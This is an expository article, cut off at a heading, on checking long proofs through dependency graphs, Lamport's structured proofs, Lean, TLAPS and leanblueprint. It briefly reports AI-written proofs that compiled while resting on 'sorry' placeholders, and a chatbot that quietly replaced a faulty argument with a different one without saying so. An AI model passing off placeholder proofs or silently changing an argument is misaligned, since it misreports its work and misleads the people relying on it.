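# Structured proofs and formalization blueprints for checking chosen steps of a long proof

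## What it takes to check part of a proof

A mathematical proof derives a claim from axioms and earlier results, but authors leave most of the small steps to the reader. For centuries, the only way to check a proof was to read it through and fill in those steps. Structured proofs and formalization blueprints let a reader check a chosen step of a long proof without reading the rest. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised the structured proof, which is written in numbered levels, where each step is justified by the steps one level below it. A blueprint is a plan, in ordinary mathematical language, for rewriting a proof as code that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes it as a map of the proof's formal statements and their dependencies.

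Some proofs are too long for referees to check in full. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls in space. It combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole after years of review. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that those delays led to the project that produced a machine-checked proof in 2014. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had turned a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code in 11 days. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) counts that code among the works that no one person could read and check end to end. Mathematicians reuse results, so one error in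 a foundational argument can undermine the later work that rests on it.

A reader who checks a few pages of a long proof written in continuous prose learns very little about the rest. Suppose page 140 contains the words "by the estimates above, the error is small". The estimates could be any of a dozen, under a hypothesis stated on page 30 and never repeated. The reader can look for them, which leads to more pages with the same problem, or take them on trust and learn only that page 140 is right if certain unnamed things are right. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* makes a similar point about pure mathematics as a whole, where many papers now rest on dependency chains too long for any one person to absorb. Readers used to be able to use the quality of the writing as a rough substitute for checking. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao observes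 that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, and that AI has broken this signal because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

### A proof as a graph

The alternative is to cut the proof into pieces and list what each piece uses. A node is one definition, lemma (an auxiliary result) or theorem, with its own statement and, where it needs one, its own proof. A dependency records that one node uses another, in its statement or in its proof. The nodes and dependencies form the dependency graph, which must contain no circular chain. Here is a small theorem in seven nodes.

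| Node | Statement | Lists | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Definition: a prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself | nothing | none needed |
| B | Every prime greater than 3 is odd | A | An even number greater than 3 has the extra divisor 2 |
| C | No prime greater than 3 is a multiple of 3 | A | Such a multiple has the extra divisor 3 |
| D | If n is odd, 8 divides n² − 1 | nothing | Put n = 2k + 1; then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and k or k + 1 is even |
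| E | If n is not a multiple of 3, then 3 divides n² − 1 | nothing | Put n = 3k ± 1; then n² − 1 = 3(3k² ± 2k) |
| F | If 8 and 3 both divide m, then 24 divides m | nothing | Put m = 8a = 3b; then m = 9m − 8m = 72a − 24b |
| G | Theorem: if p is a prime greater than 3, then 24 divides p² − 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F | B and D give the factor 8, C and E give the factor 3, and F combines them |

A local check decides whether one node follows from the nodes it lists as dependencies, taking those as given. To check G, a reader needs the six statements above it and one line of reasoning, but not the reason D is true. To check E, the reader does not need to know what a prime is. A definition such as A has nothing to prove, so the reader checks only whether it makes sense. D, E and F list no dependencies because they use only school arithmetic. Every dependency graph eventually reaches nodes that rest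 on axioms or a library of background facts.

Each node in this table needs everything in its list. Without C, the reasoning for G fails, because nothing else in the list prevents p from being a multiple of 3. If a graph shows these dependencies with ordinary arrows, a step that needs all of its premises looks the same as a step with several alternative proofs. *From Sorry to QED* (2026), which draws such graphs for computer-checked proofs, therefore replaces the arrows with links that each connect several premises to one conclusion.

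### Why local checks add up

Local checks are useful because a proof that passes all of them is correct as a whole. By the composition principle, a graph proves the intended theorem if it has no circular chain, every node follows from the nodes it lists, and the top node states that theorem.

A walk that starts at any node and moves each time to a node that the current one lists must eventually stop, because there are finitely many nodes and no cycles. It can stop only at a node that lists nothing. We can add that node to the end of a queue, delete it from the graph and from every other node's list, and repeat until the queue holds all the nodes. Each node then comes after everything it uses. The first node follows from background facts alone, so it holds. If the first k nodes hold, the next one follows from some of them, so it holds too. By induction, the top node holds. *Cost-Efficient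 Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) uses the same induction to show that CoCo-Prover, a system that generates its own lemmas on the way to a theorem, ends with a real proof. That result holds relative to the theory in which the system starts, and the theorem here is likewise as secure as the background facts.

The ban on circles rules out errors that local checks miss. Suppose the toy proof had justified B by citing G: since 24 divides p² − 1, that number is even, so p² is odd, so p is odd. This inference is valid, and so is the inference from B and the other nodes to G. Both nodes would pass their local checks, but neither would have a proof. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) includes the no-circles condition in its own definition of proof graphs, explaining that it prohibits deriving an expression from itself.

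Each local check takes the listed nodes as given, so the checks can be done in any order, and seven people could check the seven nodes independently at the same time. *Parallel Verification of Natural Deduction Proof Graphs* (2023) describes software that sorts a proof into layers, each depending only on earlier ones, and spreads the checking over several processors. In the toy proof, the first layer is A, D, E and F, the second is B and C, and the third is G. Parallel checking is faster than checking one step at a time when the graph is not a single straight chain.

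The induction also shows exactly what an incomplete check establishes. If a reader has checked every node except D and E, repeating the argument with those two as assumptions proves that the theorem holds provided D and E do. The unchecked nodes are therefore a list of the remaining hypotheses. A reader who stops halfway through continuous prose has no such list, and providing one is the main benefit of a dependency graph for someone who will never read the whole proof.

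### Three ways to fail

A proof can go wrong by failing any condition in the composition principle. If the listed dependencies form a circle, a program can find it without knowing any mathematics. The remaining errors are invalid steps, undeclared dependencies, and wrong statements or definitions.

A step is bad when its node does not follow from what the node lists. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a short example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), shows that the claim is true, so a node's truth is not evidence that the step leading to it is valid. A local check is the right way to catch this kind of error, but only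 if someone checks that node. If nobody corrects a bad step, every node that depends on it loses its support. For example, a sign error in one of OpenAI's AI-generated manuscripts undermined both that manuscript and two papers that depended on it.

An undeclared dependency is harder to see. If C were removed from G's list, most readers would still accept G, because they know that a prime above 3 is not a multiple of 3 and would supply the fact without noticing. The omission is harmless here because the fact is true. In a research proof, the remembered fact could be folklore that fails in the case at hand, or a consequence of the theorem being proved, which would make the proof circular even though the lists seemed to rule that out. A local check catches the omission only if the checker uses nothing outside the list. People find this difficult, and software does not do it by default either.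 *ProofFlow* (2025), a method for translating prose proofs into formal code, responds to an earlier method that let each step use all the preceding ones. In one of its examples, the prose derives step L3 from L2, but a version of the system without enforced dependencies proved L3 from L1 and did not use L2. The theorem still held, but a reader who checked L2 because L3 supposedly depended on it would have checked a step that the formal proof did not need. ProofFlow avoids this by proving each step from its declared premises only.

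Local checks cannot find a wrong statement or definition, because they take the wording as given. Guu imagines a library that defines "IsPrime" as prime and greater than 3. It is then possible to prove, correctly, that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who trusts the name will miss that the definition excludes 2 and 3. If node A used the same definition, G could read "24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p", and all seven nodes would pass. Under the ordinary meaning of "prime", the theorem would be false, since 2² − 1 is 3 and 3² − 1 is 8. Real cases are harder to spot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a formal proof in kinetic theory, the study of gases as large collections of particles, whose statement referred to a class of test functions. Human reviewers noticed that the class contained only the zero function, so the statement held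 trivially.

### Proof assistants

The proofs discussed so far are informal. People write them for other people and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. The notation also leaves some meanings unstated. In *The internals of Lean*, van Doorn (2024) gives the example of the plus sign, which means addition of real numbers in π + e and addition of infinite cardinals in ℵ₁ + ℵ₃. A formal proof specifies every such meaning and states every inference in a language whose rules a program can apply. Rewriting mathematics in such a language is called formalization, and the software for writing and checking the result is called a proof assistant.

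A formal proof is usually longer than the human proof it formalizes. The ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor may be very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of the field's theorems have been formalized. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines.

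Most of the projects that follow use Lean, an open-source proof assistant and programming language that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013 (de Moura 2025). Mathlib is the community library of formal definitions and theorems for Lean. Volunteers have built it up since 2017, so new projects can start from existing results. The kernel is the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects each formal proof, while the rest of Lean may help a person or an AI system find one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that trusting a proof requires trusting the kernel that checked it, but not Lean's compiler.

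In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, node B might begin like this:

```lean
theorem prime_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 3 < p) : Odd p := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce a natural number p and two hypotheses, that p is prime and that 3 is less than p. The claim, that p is odd, comes after the last colon outside the brackets. The word `by` should be followed by a proof, but here it is followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which lets unfinished code compile with a warning. This helps teams because an author can write all seven statements, leave `sorry` under the five lemmas B to F, and have Lean check immediately that G follows from the rest. De Moura compares the mathematician in such a project to a program manager who sets the architecture while people around the world "fill the holes".

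The same convenience can make G look finished while B is still empty. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the double check marks Lean's editor puts beside a finished theorem appear even when sorry remains somewhere in the theorem's dependencies. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes the gap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs, all of which had compiled, because they relied on such a placeholder. CoCo-Prover guards against this problem by marking a generated lemma as stable only when Lean has accepted it and every generated lemma it depends on is already stable.

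A correct formal proof also does not guarantee that its informal source is correct. Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to translate the faulty polynomial argument into Lean. The chatbot found the right factorization without saying so and returned a proof that Lean correctly accepted, but that proof used a different argument from the original.

### Valid, about the right thing, and understood

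The question "Is this proof correct?" combines three questions that need separate answers: whether the argument is valid, whether it proves the right statement, and whether anyone understands it. The Lean manual separates the first two. A theorem can have a valid proof even if its statement doesn't mean what readers think it means.

Validity is the easiest question to split into local checks, and the kernel can answer it for formal code of almost any length. Whether the theorem's statement is the right one is harder to check locally. To know what G claims, a reader needs A and, in a real theorem, all the definitions that A depends on, but none of the proofs. The amount of reading varies enormously. Guu notes that Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only positive integers, addition, equality and exponentiation, so anyone can inspect its formal statement quickly. His own theorem, about a symmetry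 group called the Monster, names objects from two code repositories that are too large to inspect quickly. A reader who wants to check a written paper as well as its final theorem must also compare the prose of the intermediate steps with the code.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, names two things people expect of a proof: certainty that the conclusion is true and an understanding of why. Local checks provide only the certainty. If seven people each check one node of the toy proof, together they establish the theorem, but none of them may have seen its main idea, that two separate facts about remainders combine because 8 and 3 share no factor. In a much larger case, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that passed several independent checkers,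 but he says he does not yet understand all its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) predicts that AI systems will produce many formal proofs and proposes a division of labour for handling them. The kernel and audits of dependencies and axioms would check validity, people would examine the definitions and theorem statements, and software would generate readable accounts from the checked code. The first two assignments are sensible, but the third still requires someone to compare the generated account with the code, because the account may be inaccurate. Bastounis and colleagues met the reverse problem, in which code can differ from the prose it translates.

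## Writing a proof in numbered levels

Lamport developed the structured proof while working on concurrent algorithms, in which several processes run at the same time. Correctness proofs for such algorithms are seldom deep, but they are very detailed, and a forgotten case can mean a serious bug. *How to Write a Proof* (Lamport, 1993) proposed the same style for ordinary mathematics. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that he first wrote his proofs as a sequence of lemmas, like everyone else, and soon lost track of what he had proved. Programmers handle complexity by nesting small parts inside larger ones, so he did the same with proofs.

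Lamport revised the method in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), after twenty years of use. The method rests on two principles, structure and naming. Readers of a prose proof often cannot tell whether a sentence states a new fact or justifies the previous one, or which earlier facts it uses. In a structured proof, every step has a number, and the justification for each step cites the numbers of the facts it uses.

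### Spivak's corollary, from prose to leaf steps

Lamport's example comes from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. It is a corollary of the mean value theorem, which says that a differentiable function has, somewhere between two points, a slope equal to its average slope between them. According to the corollary, if f′(x) > 0 for every x in an interval, then f is increasing on that interval. Spivak proves this in four sentences, which in paraphrase run as follows:

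> Take points a and b in the interval, with a < b. Then f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) for some x between them. Since f′ is positive there, the fraction is positive too. And b − a is positive, so f(b) > f(a).

Lamport finds three gaps in it. Spivak's definition allows an interval with only one point, or none, so there may be no a and b to take. The second sentence does not mention the mean value theorem. And the proof stops at f(b) > f(a) without explaining why that proves the corollary. A mathematician fills these gaps without noticing them, but Spivak was writing for first-year students. The top level of Lamport's structured version, slightly reworded, closes all three:

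```
Corollary. If f'(x) > 0 for every x in an interval I, f is increasing on I.

1. SUFFICES ASSUME  1.1  a and b are points of I
                    1.2  a < b
            PROVE   f(b) > f(a)
   Reason: definition of an increasing function.
2. For some x in (a, b), f'(x) = (f(b) - f(a)) / (b - a).
   Reason: 1.1, 1.2, f is differentiable on I, mean value theorem.
3. f'(x) > 0 for every x in (a, b).
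   Reason: 1.1 and the corollary's hypothesis.
4. (f(b) - f(a)) / (b - a) > 0.
   Reason: 2 and 3.
5. QED
   Reason: b - a > 0 by 1.2, so 4 gives f(b) > f(a); by 1, that is enough.
```

Step 1 is now the claim that proving f(b) > f(a) for any two such points would be enough, instead of a choice of two points. This claim is true even if the interval has no such points. The last step of every structured proof is QED, which stands for the proof's current goal, so an author who reaches an inequality still has to connect it to the theorem instead of leaving that to the reader.

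To find the remaining gaps, Lamport imagines a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. Why does step 2 follow from the mean value theorem? The theorem requires f to be continuous on [a, b], and nothing in the reason for step 2 mentions continuity. It comes from Spivak's Theorem 1, 36 pages earlier, which says that differentiable functions are continuous. Adding all this to the reason would turn it into a paragraph that hides the main line of the proof. Lamport gives step 2 a lower level instead:

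```
2. (claim as above)
   2.1  f is differentiable on [a, b].
        Reason: 1.1, and f is differentiable on I.
   2.2  f is continuous on [a, b].
        Reason: 2.1 and Theorem 1.
   2.3  QED
        Reason: 2.1, 2.2 and the mean value theorem.
```

These three are leaf steps, because named facts justify them directly. A reader who wants to check only 2.2 can copy out what it cites and get a self-contained obligation:

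```
ASSUME  f is differentiable on [a, b]                               (2.1)
        a function is continuous wherever it is differentiable      (Theorem 1)
PROVE   f is continuous on [a, b]
```

Someone checking this leaf needs to read those three lines and the definitions of "differentiable" and "continuous". They can ignore the mean value theorem, steps 3 to 5 and the reason for 2.1.

The appendix to Lamport's paper contains a machine-checked version of the proof, and comparing the two versions shows how hard it is to list dependencies completely by hand. Steps 2.1 and 2.3 of the handwritten version each leave out a dependency, though harmlessly. Step 2.1 also needs the fact that I contains every point between a and b, which the formal version proves in an additional top-level step. Step 2.3 also needs a < b, which, as Lamport notes, Spivak's statement of the mean value theorem leaves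 implicit. The formal proof as printed also has a step it doesn't need. No later step cites the counterpart of step 3, because step 4 derives f′(x) > 0 again from the corollary's hypothesis. Spivak's four sentences have become 21 leaf steps, which rest on two theorems and five facts about real numbers that Lamport states without proof.

### What each kind of step changes

Lamport (2022) explains in *Making Math More Rigorous* that every point in a structured proof has a current goal and a set of usable facts. The kinds of step differ in how they affect the goal and the facts.

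| Step | What its own proof must show | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion F | F | F becomes usable |
| ASSUME A, PROVE B | B, with A usable inside this proof only | "A implies B" becomes usable |
| SUFFICES ASSUME A, PROVE B | that "A implies B" would establish the current goal | the goal becomes B, and A is usable for the rest of this level |
| CASE F | the current goal, with F usable inside this proof only | "F implies the goal" becomes usable |
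| PICK x with P(x) | that such an x exists | x has a name, and P(x) is usable |
| QED | the current goal | this level is finished, and the step above it becomes usable |

Step 1 of the Spivak proof is a SUFFICES step, so its assumptions 1.1 and 1.2 are available in steps 2 to 5 but not in the reason for step 1. If step 1 had been a plain ASSUME/PROVE, the assumptions would have been available only inside its own proof, and steps 2 to 5 would have had to move down a level. A proof of F by contradiction starts with SUFFICES ASSUME not F, PROVE FALSE. In a proof by cases, the final QED step cites all the cases and shows that they cover every possibility, for example that every number is either at least 0 or below 0.

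The numbering determines which steps an author may cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 can use the three steps before it in its own level, steps 3.1 and 3.2 one level up, and steps 1 and 2 at the top, along with the assumptions in force at those levels. It cannot use 2.4.1. Suppose that step 2 covers the case where n is even, and that 2.1 concludes that n² is a multiple of 4. If step 3 covers odd n, citing 2.1 there would rely on a fact that is false for those n. Lamport forbids citations into another step's proof even when no assumption makes them invalid, because they make the proof harder to read. If step 3 needs a fact from inside the proof of step 2, the author has to move that fact up to a level that both steps can use. The rule also excludes circular arguments, since every citation points to a step whose proof is already complete.

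Lamport's proofs often go more than six levels deep, and a number like 3.1.1.1.1.2 is hard to read, so he shortens it to ⟨6⟩2, meaning the second step of some level-6 proof. Many steps can share that name, but a valid reference to it always means the most recent one. This is because the only level-6 steps usable at any point are the earlier steps of the level-6 proof containing that point, and those all have different final numbers.

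### When to stop expanding

The right level of detail in a proof for other people depends on what they know. For authors checking their own work, Lamport's 1993 rule is to expand the proof until the lowest statements are obvious, and then go one level further. The extra level guards against the author's own judgement, because a step that only seems obvious is often hard to justify in writing. Someone writing a proof already believes the theorem, and Lamport warns in the 2011 paper that the wish to confirm this belief makes gaps easy to miss.

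The rule also prevents shortcuts such as saying that one case is similar to another. The author instead has to find the general step that makes both cases easy. For publication, Lamport suggests keeping the detailed version for the author, referees and interested colleagues, and printing a shorter one with the lower levels condensed into brief paragraphs. The author therefore chooses how deep the printed proof goes. A leaf step can still hide a gap, and a referee who doubts a step can ask for another level.

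### The errors that Lamport found

Lamport's best-known example is a proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem: if there are one-to-one functions from set A into set B and from B into A, then the elements of A and B can be paired off exactly. About twenty years before the 1993 paper, he started expanding a half-page proof from John Kelley's textbook *General Topology* for an introductory class. Five pages in, he realized that the proof was wrong. When he later wanted to use it as an example in a lecture, he reread it repeatedly and could not find the error. He then began to rewrite it as a structured proof and found the error within minutes.

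Lamport's paper does not say what the error was. Ayala-Rincón and Silva reprint Kelley's proof and identify the error in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*. The proof concerns two functions, f from A to B and g from B to A. A point's ancestors are the points from which it can be reached by applying f and g repeatedly. Kelley sorts the points of each set by whether they have an even, odd or infinite number of ancestors, and claims that f sends the even points of A exactly onto the odd points of B. This fails if applying the functions repeatedly leads from a point back to itself. Suppose A contains only 1 and B contains only 2, with f(1) = 2 and g(2) = 1. Each point then has two ancestors, itself and the other point, so f sends an even point to an even point. Ayala-Rincón and Silva repair the proof by counting ancestors as a sequence, with repeats, so that points in such a cycle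 have infinitely many.

Kelley's pairing is still correct. A circle contains an even number of points, so all its points in A are even. Kelley's final function uses f on those points, and f pairs them correctly with the circle's points in B. The bad step did not lead to a false theorem, which may help explain why people missed it on rereading.

Lamport reports further cases from his work with Martín Abadi. When they rewrote the conventional proofs in one of their papers, they found serious mistakes in almost every proof, although the theorems were true. In their next collaboration, they repeatedly sketched convincing proofs on the blackboard, then discovered while trying to write structured versions that the conjectures were false. These accounts come from one person, who believed in the method and was looking for errors. He never compared structured proofs with equally careful rewrites in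 prose, so we cannot tell from his accounts how much of the benefit comes from the numbering and how much from the additional detail.

The format also requires care. Lamport describes a mathematician who looked for Kelley's error by writing a structured proof and failed, then found it while typing up the proof for Lamport to read. In one of Ayala-Rincón and Silva's own examples, the lemma assumes that a certain depth is at least D(τ), but they write in a leaf step that the depth is greater than D(τ) "by hypothesis". This small slip is harmless because the rest of the proof needs only the weaker inequality. It is also easy to find because they give the source in the leaf step, so a reader can compare the two lines.

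Lamport's estimate of how often published mathematics is wrong has a similarly narrow base. The 1993 paper says that as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals may contain incorrect theorems or proofs. The evidence, given in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022), is 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman, an unusually careful reader, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. Of these, 28 (one third) reported what Lamport judged to be serious errors, and 11 of those 28 (about 13% of all the reviews) reported incorrect results. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologizes for having told audiences that a third of papers contain incorrect theorems.

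The papers Bergman reviewed were not a random sample. They all came from his own specialty, mostly ring theory. Lamport takes some comfort from having counted 17 errors in the first 51 reviews on two occasions about 25 years apart. But the second time, he classified one borderline review so that the totals would match, and matching totals don't show that he chose the same papers both times. The figure is good evidence that careful reviewers find many errors, but only weak evidence about mathematics in general. Two of the eight incorrect results among those 51 reviews were wrong because they relied on another paper that Bergman had found to be wrong.

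### Sending each leaf to an automatic prover

Lamport, in *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*, describes a conflict between making proofs easy to write and making them likely to be correct. Ordinary proofs are easy to write but often wrong. Mechanical checkers almost rule out false theorems, but make true ones very difficult to prove. Structured proofs that people check by hand fall between the two. The same format also works for mechanical checking, and TLA+, Lamport's language for specifying computer systems, has constructs for writing structured proofs.

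The TLA+ proof system, TLAPS, includes a proof manager that reads a hierarchical proof, turns its leaves into obligations and sends these to automatic provers (Chaudhuri, Doligez and colleagues, *Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA+ Proof System*, 2010). *Simpler Specifications and Easier Proofs of Distributed Algorithms Using History Variables* (2018) describes an obligation as a formula of the form P ⇒ Q, meaning that the goal holds if the assumptions do. By then TLAPS tried three provers in turn and reported a failure only if none succeeded. In a leaf, the user writes `BY` followed by the facts to use, and `DEF` followed by the definitions to expand. If the leaf needs no additional facts or definitions, the user can just write `OBVIOUS`.

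*TLA+ Proofs* (Cousineau, Doligez and colleagues, 2012) shows what happens when a step's list of dependencies is incomplete. The paper proves that Peterson's algorithm never lets two processes into a critical section of code at the same time. The proof uses a property called Inv, which should hold at the start and remain true after every move the algorithm makes. The first step claims that the initial state satisfies Inv, and its proof is `BY DEF Init, Inv`. The provers fail, and TLAPS prints the obligation they received. It contains two names from the definition of Inv, TypeOK and I, without their definitions, because TLAPS hides a definition unless the author cites it. The step passes once the proof cites both names. Checking a leaf by machine therefore tests its list of dependencies as well as its logic, although TLAPS supplies some assumptions automatically, such as those in the theorem's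 own statement.

The second step, that every move preserves Inv, produces a 65-line obligation that the default provers cannot prove. The user can either send it to an SMT solver, an automatic prover that is good at arithmetic, which proves it in a few seconds, or divide the step into a lower level with separate steps for the two halves of Inv. The author therefore expands a leaf step when the provers fail on it, rather than judging whether it is obvious. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend writing the new lower steps without proofs at first, adjusting them until the QED step passes, and then proving them in any order. Their proof for Peterson's algorithm is about 130 lines long, and one for a more complicated algorithm with the same purpose is 800 lines.

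*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) gives a rule that applies the composition principle to a tree of claims. A claim counts as proved if the provers accept its direct proof, or if all its sub-claims are proved and the provers confirm that together they establish the claim.

TLAPS also accepts incomplete proofs and can list the steps that lack proofs. An author can mark a gap as deliberate with the keyword `OMITTED`, which works roughly like Lean's `sorry`. Cousineau and colleagues left a gap at the top level of their own proof. TLAPS could not yet check their QED step because it needed temporal logic, which deals with what remains true over time. TLAPS had therefore confirmed the three steps below the theorem, but not the inference from them to the theorem. They considered that inference trivial, and because it has its own step, a reader can judge it separately.

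The reader must also trust the prover's answer. *A TLA+ Proof System* (2008) describes an early design in which the proof assistant Isabelle certified the obligations that both available provers handled. Two years later, Chaudhuri and colleagues also accepted answers from SMT solvers that Isabelle did not recheck. They argued that an error in a computer system is far more likely to come from a wrong specification than from a false proof that TLAPS accepted because of a bug. That argument is reasonable for engineering, but they also say that they did not design TLAPS as a foundation for mathematics.

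### Mizar, Isar and formal proof sketches

Chaudhuri and colleagues call hierarchical proofs a variant of natural deduction, a logical system in which assumptions hold for a limited part of the proof. They note that other proof languages use the same approach, including those of the proof assistants Mizar and Isabelle, whose structured language is called Isar. In each, the author writes the intermediate claims, and the software finds the small inferences between them. Lamport's PICK corresponds to `consider` in Mizar and `obtain` in Isar. TLA+ differs mainly in that it isn't tied to any one prover.

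To write one of Freek Wiedijk's formal proof sketches, the author starts with a complete Mizar proof and deletes steps and references until what remains reads like a textbook proof. The sketch is still grammatical Mizar, and the only errors the checker reports are that some inferences lack sufficient justification. Readers of Lamport's proofs can open lower levels as needed, but a sketch has only one level, so its readers need the full proof to see the omitted steps.

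### Objections and Lamport's replies

When Lamport first presented the method to mathematicians, many accused him of taking the fun out of mathematics. He writes in the 2011 paper that he cannot recall an objection based on a rational argument. He accepts the complaint that structured proofs are longer, because a rigorous proof has to contain details that prose proofs leave out. He replies that each added detail makes a prose proof harder to follow, while a structured proof puts the detail on lower levels that a reader can skip. He admits that skipping is awkward on paper, and he expected hypertext to solve this by hiding the lower levels until a reader opens them.

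In a related complaint, a referee of one of Lamport's papers found its long structured proofs very tedious and said that they did not separate routine manipulations from surprising steps. Lamport answers that the same proofs in prose would have been even more tedious, but he agrees that they were too detailed for the journal's readers. The editor then found a second referee to read the proofs. This referee thought the hierarchy might be the only way to present long proofs that are both detailed and readable, but still asked for a few words at the start about the idea.

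Both referees were asking for the main idea, and this objection is harder to dismiss than Lamport suggests. He replies that prose proofs rarely explain why they work either, and that an author can place a proof sketch, a short informal explanation, before the steps at any level, so that it sits next to the part it explains. But the sketch is an addition to the structure, and authors still have to write it well. The 1993 paper is more cautious. It reports that sceptical readers who check for errors much prefer structured proofs to conventional ones, that people who want to skim are less happy with them, and that the format does not seem ideal for someone who wants only the important ideas.

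### Whether levels help readers understand

In 1983, Uri Leron proposed a different kind of structured proof, intended for teaching. His top level summarizes the main ideas in prose, and lower levels supply the details. Between levels he adds a passage called an "elevator", which explains why the proof will take a certain direction next. He said he knew of no way to prove or disprove the benefits he claimed for the method, but later authors in mathematics education recommended it, sometimes as if research had confirmed those benefits.

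Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested structured proofs with students. They used two short theorems, each with a linear and a structured proof. The first theorem is that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except 0, and its proof uses familiar calculus. The second is that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and its proof uses a method less familiar to students. In interviews, three of six students valued the summary at the top of the structured proof, but five complained that the proof "jumped around", as had nine of twelve students in an earlier pilot. One interviewee had to keep turning back to remember what claim 2c was, and drew arrows between the claims and their proofs.

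For the larger study, the researchers recruited 300 mathematics students from 50 highly ranked US departments. Each read one proof online, with random assignment to a linear version, a structured version or a structured version with an introduction to the format. The students then answered questions without being able to look back at the proof. The introduction made no significant difference to the scores, so the researchers combined the two structured groups. These are the percentages of correct answers:

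| Question | Calculus proof: linear (67 students) | Calculus proof: structured (135) | Primes proof: linear (33) | Primes proof: structured (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Transfer the idea to a new problem | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Justification, first question | 85 | 88 | 54 | 40 |
| Justification, second question | 85 | 80 | not asked | not asked |
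| Apply the proof to a diagram | 69 | 78 | not asked | not asked |
| Apply the proof to an example | not asked | not asked | 91 | 63 |

Only two of the nine differences were statistically significant. Readers of the structured calculus proof were better at choosing a summary (p = 0.043), and readers of the linear primes proof were better at applying the proof to an example. The first result is weak, because nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one apparent effect about 37% of the time even if format had no effect. Students' opinions of the structured format depended on the introduction. Without it, 20 liked the structured version and 37 disliked it; with it, 33 liked it and 21 did not.

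The study does not support the claim that levels improve understanding in general. It is weaker evidence about Lamport's format, which uses numbered assertions and exact citations where Leron uses summaries and commentary. The proofs were also short, although Leron recommended his method for long and complicated ones, and the students had almost no practice with it. Most importantly, Fuller and colleagues asked what readers remembered, but did not ask anyone to find a bad step or to check a chosen step with the proof in front of them. Lamport's numbering is meant to make that kind of checking easier.

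## Drawing up a blueprint and keeping it true to the code

In a large formalization, one group often plans the proof and another writes the code. A blueprint gives both groups the same list of nodes. Mathematicians write the statements and informal proofs, and Lean programmers turn them into code.

Hales made such a plan for the Kepler conjecture. Massot (2025) writes in *Coordinating large formalization projects* that the formal proof required a major reorganization of the proof on paper, and that the book *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs* accompanied it. The project offered cash bounties for 700 lemmas, and about ten people earned some of them. A bounty on a single lemma makes sense only if the lemma is stated precisely enough for someone to prove it without working on the rest.

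The tool leanblueprint shows which lemmas already have formal proofs, which a printed book cannot do. Patrick Massot, a mathematician at Université Paris-Saclay, created it in 2020 for the Sphere Eversion Project, which formalized Stephen Smale's 1958 theorem that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing if it can pass through itself. Users write a blueprint in ordinary LaTeX, the typesetting language that most mathematicians use, with a few extra commands. The tool produces a PDF, a website and a coloured dependency graph. Massot chose LaTeX so that people could paste in text from existing papers and contribute without knowing Lean. In September 2025 he listed 36 projects that used the tool.

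### One node in the markup

Here is node G from the toy proof, the theorem that 24 divides p² − 1, in leanblueprint's markup:

```latex
\begin{theorem}
  \label{thm:twentyfour}
  \lean{twentyfour_dvd}
  \leanok
  \uses{def:prime}
  If $p$ is a prime greater than 3, then 24 divides $p^2 - 1$.
\end{theorem}

\begin{proof}
  \leanok
  \uses{lem:odd, lem:not_three, lem:eight, lem:three, lem:combine}
  By the first two lemmas, $p$ is odd and not a multiple of 3.
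  The next two give the factors 8 and 3, and the last combines them.
\end{proof}
```

The label is the node's name in the blueprint, and `\lean` gives the name of the matching theorem in the code. `\uses` lists the labels of the nodes G depends on. The first `\uses` list, which contains only the definition of a prime, is for the statement, and the second is for the proof.

The tool's documentation, *Lean blueprints* on PyPI, describes `\leanok` as a claim that the surrounding text is fully formalized. In the example, the statement and proof are both in Lean, so the author types it once for each. If the proof appears elsewhere in the document, such as in an appendix, the author adds `\proves{thm:twentyfour}` to it so that the tool can match it with its theorem. `\notready` marks a statement whose informal text still needs work before anyone tries to formalize it. There are two other commands,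 one to mark a node that is already in Mathlib and one to link a node to an online discussion.

### What the colours mean

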